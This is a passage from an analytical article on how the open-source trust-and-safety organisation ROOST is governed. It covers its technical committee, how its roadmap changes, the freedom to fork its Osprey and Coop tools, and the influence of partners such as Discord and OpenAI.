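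Three of the eight members can't outvote the rest, so the narrow range of employers is probably a bigger problem. Bertucio had said that the TDC would represent different kinds of user, but all the outside employers on ROOST's June list are large technology or payments companies, not the small platforms that ROOST most wants to help. Several members do have experience elsewhere, including Thorley, who built systems for sharing information about terrorist content across platforms.

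It is also unclear how much say the board had in choosing the first members. Bertucio wrote that ROOST had "recruited" them for their expertise and their involvement in the community. According to ROOST's list of its posts, it introduced the committee eleven days before it introduced most of the directors. My best guess from these dates is that staff chose the members and a small early board then approved them, but ROOST has not described the process.

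Members serve 18-month terms, so the first committee's terms should end around June 2027. Towards the end of that period, ROOST plans to work with the committee to decide how to choose successors. Sitting members will therefore help write rules that could keep them in place. Letting maintainers and small platforms nominate candidates would reduce that problem.

The TDC is almost certainly the Technical Advisory Committee that ROOST promised in 2025, under a new name. In June of that year, ROOST said the committee would bring together engineers to shape the design and principles of its tools, which is close to the TDC's job. At the launch, François had named Roblox and Chris DiBona as co-chairs. Koneru now fills the Roblox post, but DiBona isn't on the TDC, and ROOST doesn't appear to have explained why. Rao, a member of staff, took the co-chair post intended for an outside adviser.

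### How does the roadmap change?

Bertucio describes a public process in which technical leads propose a direction, others comment, and the leads revise the plan until there is broad agreement. ROOST's staff wrote the first draft, drawing on research with users, conversations with partners and their own experience. They published it on the day they introduced the TDC. Members may have seen it beforehand, but the committee had little opportunity to set the direction as a group.

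The draft drew some detailed suggestions on GitHub. One person proposed "cascading" rules for Coop, in which a cheap AI model would check every image and a more expensive one would check only those the first flagged. Another asked for better support for formatted text. Neither idea is on the May 2026 roadmap, though maintainers may be considering them elsewhere. The most detailed reply on ROOST's behalf went to the account "tgthorley", which apparently belongs to Thorley of the TDC.

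The clearest case of outside feedback changing ROOST's plans is Coop 1.0. In December 2025, Shen listed Coop's priorities for 2026 as checks on the quality of moderators' decisions, better search, improved content matching and a connection to Osprey. By May, ROOST had scheduled all four for after version 1.0 and was using that release mainly to make Coop easier to install and safer to run. It said the community had found the software too complicated, partly because of design choices left over from when Coop was a commercial product.

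*Coop 1.0*, ROOST's June release announcement, also credits platforms already using the software with prompting several smaller improvements, such as better handling of a user's history. Outsiders can therefore change ROOST's priorities, even without a vote.

They have had less success changing its scope. Many users pleaded for an openly licensed classifier that could find new CSAM. ROOST agreed that the need was urgent, but it doesn't build detection models itself. It has also ruled out age verification for now, as well as tools for a platform's ordinary users. Requests outside the roadmap go on a separate wishlist.

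ROOST's timelines also depend on how many engineers and contributors it has. With engineers in short supply, a company that offers finished code may have more influence than a committee member with a good idea.

### A hypothetical dispute

Suppose Osprey has two maintainers, Ana and Ben, who disagree about shadow mode, a planned feature for testing a rule before it affects users. Ana wants every new rule to spend 24 hours in shadow mode, to prevent mistaken bans. Ben objects that a platform under a spam attack can't wait a day.

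1. **Rough consensus.** Ana and Ben discuss the problem in Osprey's public issue tracker, where anyone can comment. Rough consensus usually means going ahead once the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if someone still disagrees. This is difficult with only two people, but they might settle on a 24-hour default with an emergency override.
2. **The TDC.** If they remain stuck, the TDC can break the tie. ROOST has not published the committee's voting rules, and eight members could split four to four. It is also unclear whether Elizabeth would have to stand aside because Discord uses Osprey.
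3. **ROOST's control.** Suppose the TDC backs Ana, but Ben still refuses to accept the code. ROOST has the technical power to overrule Ben. Its published grounds for replacing a maintainer are inactivity, a vacancy and misconduct, so it would have to decide whether defying the TDC counts as misconduct.
4. **A fork.** Ben can copy Osprey and develop a version without the delay. For such a small change, a platform could just edit its own copy and keep taking most of ROOST's updates. A full fork would make more sense if Ben and ROOST disagreed about many things.

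### Does the freedom to fork limit ROOST's power?

ROOST acknowledges that it has ultimate control over the repositories, but calls the freedom to fork "a very real check on that control". It argues that it has to treat contributors well because they can take the code and leave.

A platform that runs Osprey on its own servers could legally keep using it if ROOST closed or took the project in a bad direction. ROOST listed Osprey in December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people sell the code. ROOST can't withdraw the licence from copies it has already released. Smyte's customers had no such protection when Twitter cut them off.

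Maintaining a fork is much harder than starting one. Its developers would have to fix security flaws, adapt to new kinds of abuse and persuade other platforms to switch. They would probably need a new name, since the Apache licence doesn't cover trademarks. They would also lose ROOST's staff and its relationships with partners. For a fork of Coop, those partners would include the people at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) who have helped ROOST improve its reports.

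Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* points out that even simplified software requires training for complex uses. Volunteers who struggle to install the original Coop will not maintain a rival version of it.

Discord could probably maintain its own fork of Osprey, because its engineers wrote the original. The threat of a fork therefore gives the most leverage to large companies, which already have other ways to influence ROOST. Small platforms could benefit if a larger one started a fork. For example, after the owner of the database Redis restricted its licence in 2024, Amazon, Google and other companies backed a fork called Valkey, which anyone can use.

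There is no sign of a serious rival to either of ROOST's main tools. ROOST's GitHub page showed 47 forks of Osprey and 31 of Coop in June 2026, but people often create a fork just to prepare a contribution to the original. The freedom to fork is good protection if ROOST abandons a tool or closes its code, but it gives a small platform little help in an ordinary argument about which feature should come first.

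### What Discord and OpenAI supply

Discord influenced Osprey before ROOST had any committees. Its engineers designed the software for Discord's needs, and ROOST chose the features of version 1.0 to make the main parts of that design useful to other platforms. When ROOST planned the next features, it shadowed analysts at Discord, among others. This is a sensible way to develop a tool, and Discord has good reason to want Osprey to be well maintained. But the problems of a large chat service are likely to get more attention than those of platforms ROOST has never observed.

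OpenAI contributes AI models. In October 2025 it worked with ROOST to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that checks whether content breaks a platform's written policy. Anyone can study, modify and reuse the model, and OpenAI can't take back copies people have downloaded.

OpenAI has more control over the CSAM classifier it announced in November 2026. ROOST's users had been pleading for this tool, but organisations need OpenAI's approval to use it. ROOST says they must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and that Coop is the only free tool that does both. Some restriction is reasonable, since offenders could use an unrestricted classifier to find images that evade it.

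ROOST has some influence over its partners in return. Coop displays a model card for each outside model, describing how the model works, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. Coop leaves a field blank if the developer has not supplied the information. OpenAI published a model card for the classifier, and ROOST calls this card the first for any CSAM classifier. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

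These are OpenAI's own tests. ROOST has started independent research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Portnoff, its first Scientific Fellow and an original member of the TDC. If the research covers OpenAI's classifier or Google's detection service, ROOST will be judging its founding partners' products. Publishing unfavourable results about those products would be good evidence of its independence.

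Organisations other than the founding partners also supply models. By November 2026, the ROOST Model Community included models from Mistral, Musubi, Zentropi and the Canadian research institute Mila, alongside several from Roblox. This gives platforms alternatives for detecting many kinds of abuse. But because ROOST doesn't make its own detection models, it can offer only what other organisations are willing to share.

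### Why Coop is different

ROOST has more freedom with Coop than with Osprey, because it bought Coop's technology from Cove instead of receiving it from a founding partner. Notion, an early Cove customer, still uses Coop, but no founding partner is as closely connected to Coop as Discord is to Osprey. The donors who paid for the purchase might have attached conditions, though there is no public evidence that they did.

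Coop also has to meet an outside standard. On 9 November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added it to a registry of more than 250 open projects, including Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, that governments and UN agencies use to find technology. ROOST says the alliance reviewed Coop against nine indicators, which cover:

- an open licence, clear ownership and good documentation;
- privacy and design that avoids harm;
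- platform independence, which generally means that the software can't depend on closed components without an open alternative;
- a contribution to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

OpenAI's classifier is compatible with this because it is optional, and a platform can connect Coop to other models. The listing gives ROOST a reason to keep the classifier optional. But Coop could meet the requirements ROOST describes even if ROOST's staff made every decision, because none of them gives users a say in the project.
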